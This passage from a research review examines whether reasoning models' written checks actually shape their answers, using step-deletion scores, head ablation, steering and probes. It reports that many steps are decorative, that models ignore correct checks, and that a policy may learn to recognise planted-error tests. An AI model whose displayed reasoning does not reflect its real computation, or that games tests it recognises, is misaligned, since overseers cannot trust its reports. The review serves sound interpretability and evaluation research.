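In an invented example, rollout A ends by checking the answer, substituting 14 into the fraction. With the earlier steps intact, the policy gives 14 a probability of 0.98, or 0.97 if the experimenter garbles the check. With the earlier steps altered, the probability is 0.60 with the check intact and 0.10 with it garbled. The score is the average of the two differences, ½ (0.01 + 0.50), or about 0.26. Deleting the check only from the correct solution would have made it look useless, even though it makes the right answer much more likely when the earlier steps are wrong.

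A 2026 revision of the paper extends the test to models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, but the trend was uneven. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy.

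Most of the decorative steps were calculations, so the 35% doesn't estimate how many checks are fake. Some checks also scored near zero, including correct ones that the model ignored when the steps before them were wrong. The score takes absolute values, so a step that misleads the model counts as much as one that helps it. The most useful part of the score for testing verification is the change measured with the earlier steps altered, calculated only for checks and with its sign kept.

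Zhao and colleagues also retrained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on solutions without the low-scoring steps. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average output length fell from 732 tokens to 488. This is a reduction of a third, although the paper claims 66%. The result still suggests that the model can do without many of these steps.

### Intervening on activations

Since a model may not use the information that a probe can read, experimenters also change its activations and observe what it does.

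Lee and colleagues chose a task in which a 3-billion-parameter model combines numbers to reach a target and always marks an attempt as "this works" or "not". They found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads attend to the target number when the model reaches it. They then narrowed these to three by calculating how strongly each head activates later components associated with words such as "success".

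On 300 puzzles the model had solved, disabling either set of heads made it reject its correct answers almost every time and keep searching. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads controlled for general damage. Disabling only the later "success" components made the model less certain but did not usually change its verdict, so those components are only part of the mechanism.

Before reinforcement learning, disabling the 33 heads had a similar effect, while disabling the three had a weaker one. Lee and colleagues suggest that training strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. In a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, they had to disable 351 heads. Even then, the model usually marked the right answer as wrong before correcting itself.

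All 300 test cases contained right answers, so the experiment showed only that disabling the heads stopped the model from recognising success. Testing whether the heads also catch mistakes would require including wrong attempts and checking whether the altered model accepts them.

Other experiments use steering, which strengthens a direction in the model's activations. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it at checks that the model had written correctly but ignored, following the earlier error instead. This recovered up to 51% of the right answers in those cases, which suggests that the checks contained usable information that the model was not using.

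Steering experiments need a random vector of the same size as a control. In a related test on AIME problems, Zhao and colleagues tried to make a Nemotron model ignore a corrupted step. Steering with their direction restored the right answer in 91.2% of cases, but a random vector did so in 76.5%. For a Qwen model on MATH problems, the figures were 69.2% and 30.2%, and this larger gap is much better evidence that the effect is specific to their direction. These figures all come from the best-performing layer, so they somewhat overstate the effect.

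Phan and colleagues extracted their direction by comparing runs with planted mistakes to runs without them. They report that adding it makes models better at finding mistakes and improves results when the models have more time to reason, while subtracting it makes them worse at finding mistakes. This test should also measure how often the models report mistakes in correct solutions.

Two other studies detected signals in models but had little success using them to change the models' behaviour. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, predicted whether a solution was right with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing, but could not use the signal to correct errors. The models rated their own confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions, nearly as high as the 4.87 for right ones. Jia and Mu steered 11,556 continuations along a single direction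 without changing how the model handled planted errors. Steering along eight directions changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error. A model may still use a signal even when such an intervention fails, because adding a fixed vector is a crude way to alter a computation that may depend on many components.

The way labels are assigned can also distort a probe's results. Jia and Mu's probe was 99.9% accurate when labels were assigned by keyword, but 75.0% accurate on the same activations when a language model assigned them. The keyword labels partly reflected which kind of error the researchers had planted, so the probe could score well by recognising the kind of error.

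### Controls for a training comparison

A fair test of whether step rewards or hints teach a model to check its work would start every run from the same model. One run would use the scaffold and another would train on verified answers alone, with the same problems and number of updates. A third could use a sham scaffold, such as hints for the wrong problem or step scores in random order, to test whether the content of the hints or scores matters.

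The runs will probably differ in accuracy by the end, so they should be compared both at equal compute, which shows what a developer gets for the same spending, and at checkpoints with equal accuracy, which helps to separate better checking from better solving. To test error-catching, the experimenter can also give every model the same flawed solutions, so that a model that makes fewer mistakes doesn't get a smaller or harder set. These shared solutions will differ from what at least some of the models write, so the test should also include errors from each model's own solutions.

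Each method needs several training runs with different random seeds. The standard error of 3.0 points in the dependence example accounts only for variation from the choice of test problems. Suppose the loss from removing hints also varies between runs of the same method, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Comparing one run of each method then adds a standard error of 7.1 points, which more test problems cannot reduce. Using five runs of each method reduces it to 3.2 points.

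Written checks are weaker evidence of how a policy reaches its answers if a PRM or another grader rewarded the reasoning during training. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders do not see the chain of thought during training, which would remove any direct reward for writing checks. Planting errors is still informative for a policy trained with a PRM, because the result depends on the final answer and not on how convincing the checks sound. The planted errors have to differ in kind from those the policy saw in training, or it may have learned to recognise the test.
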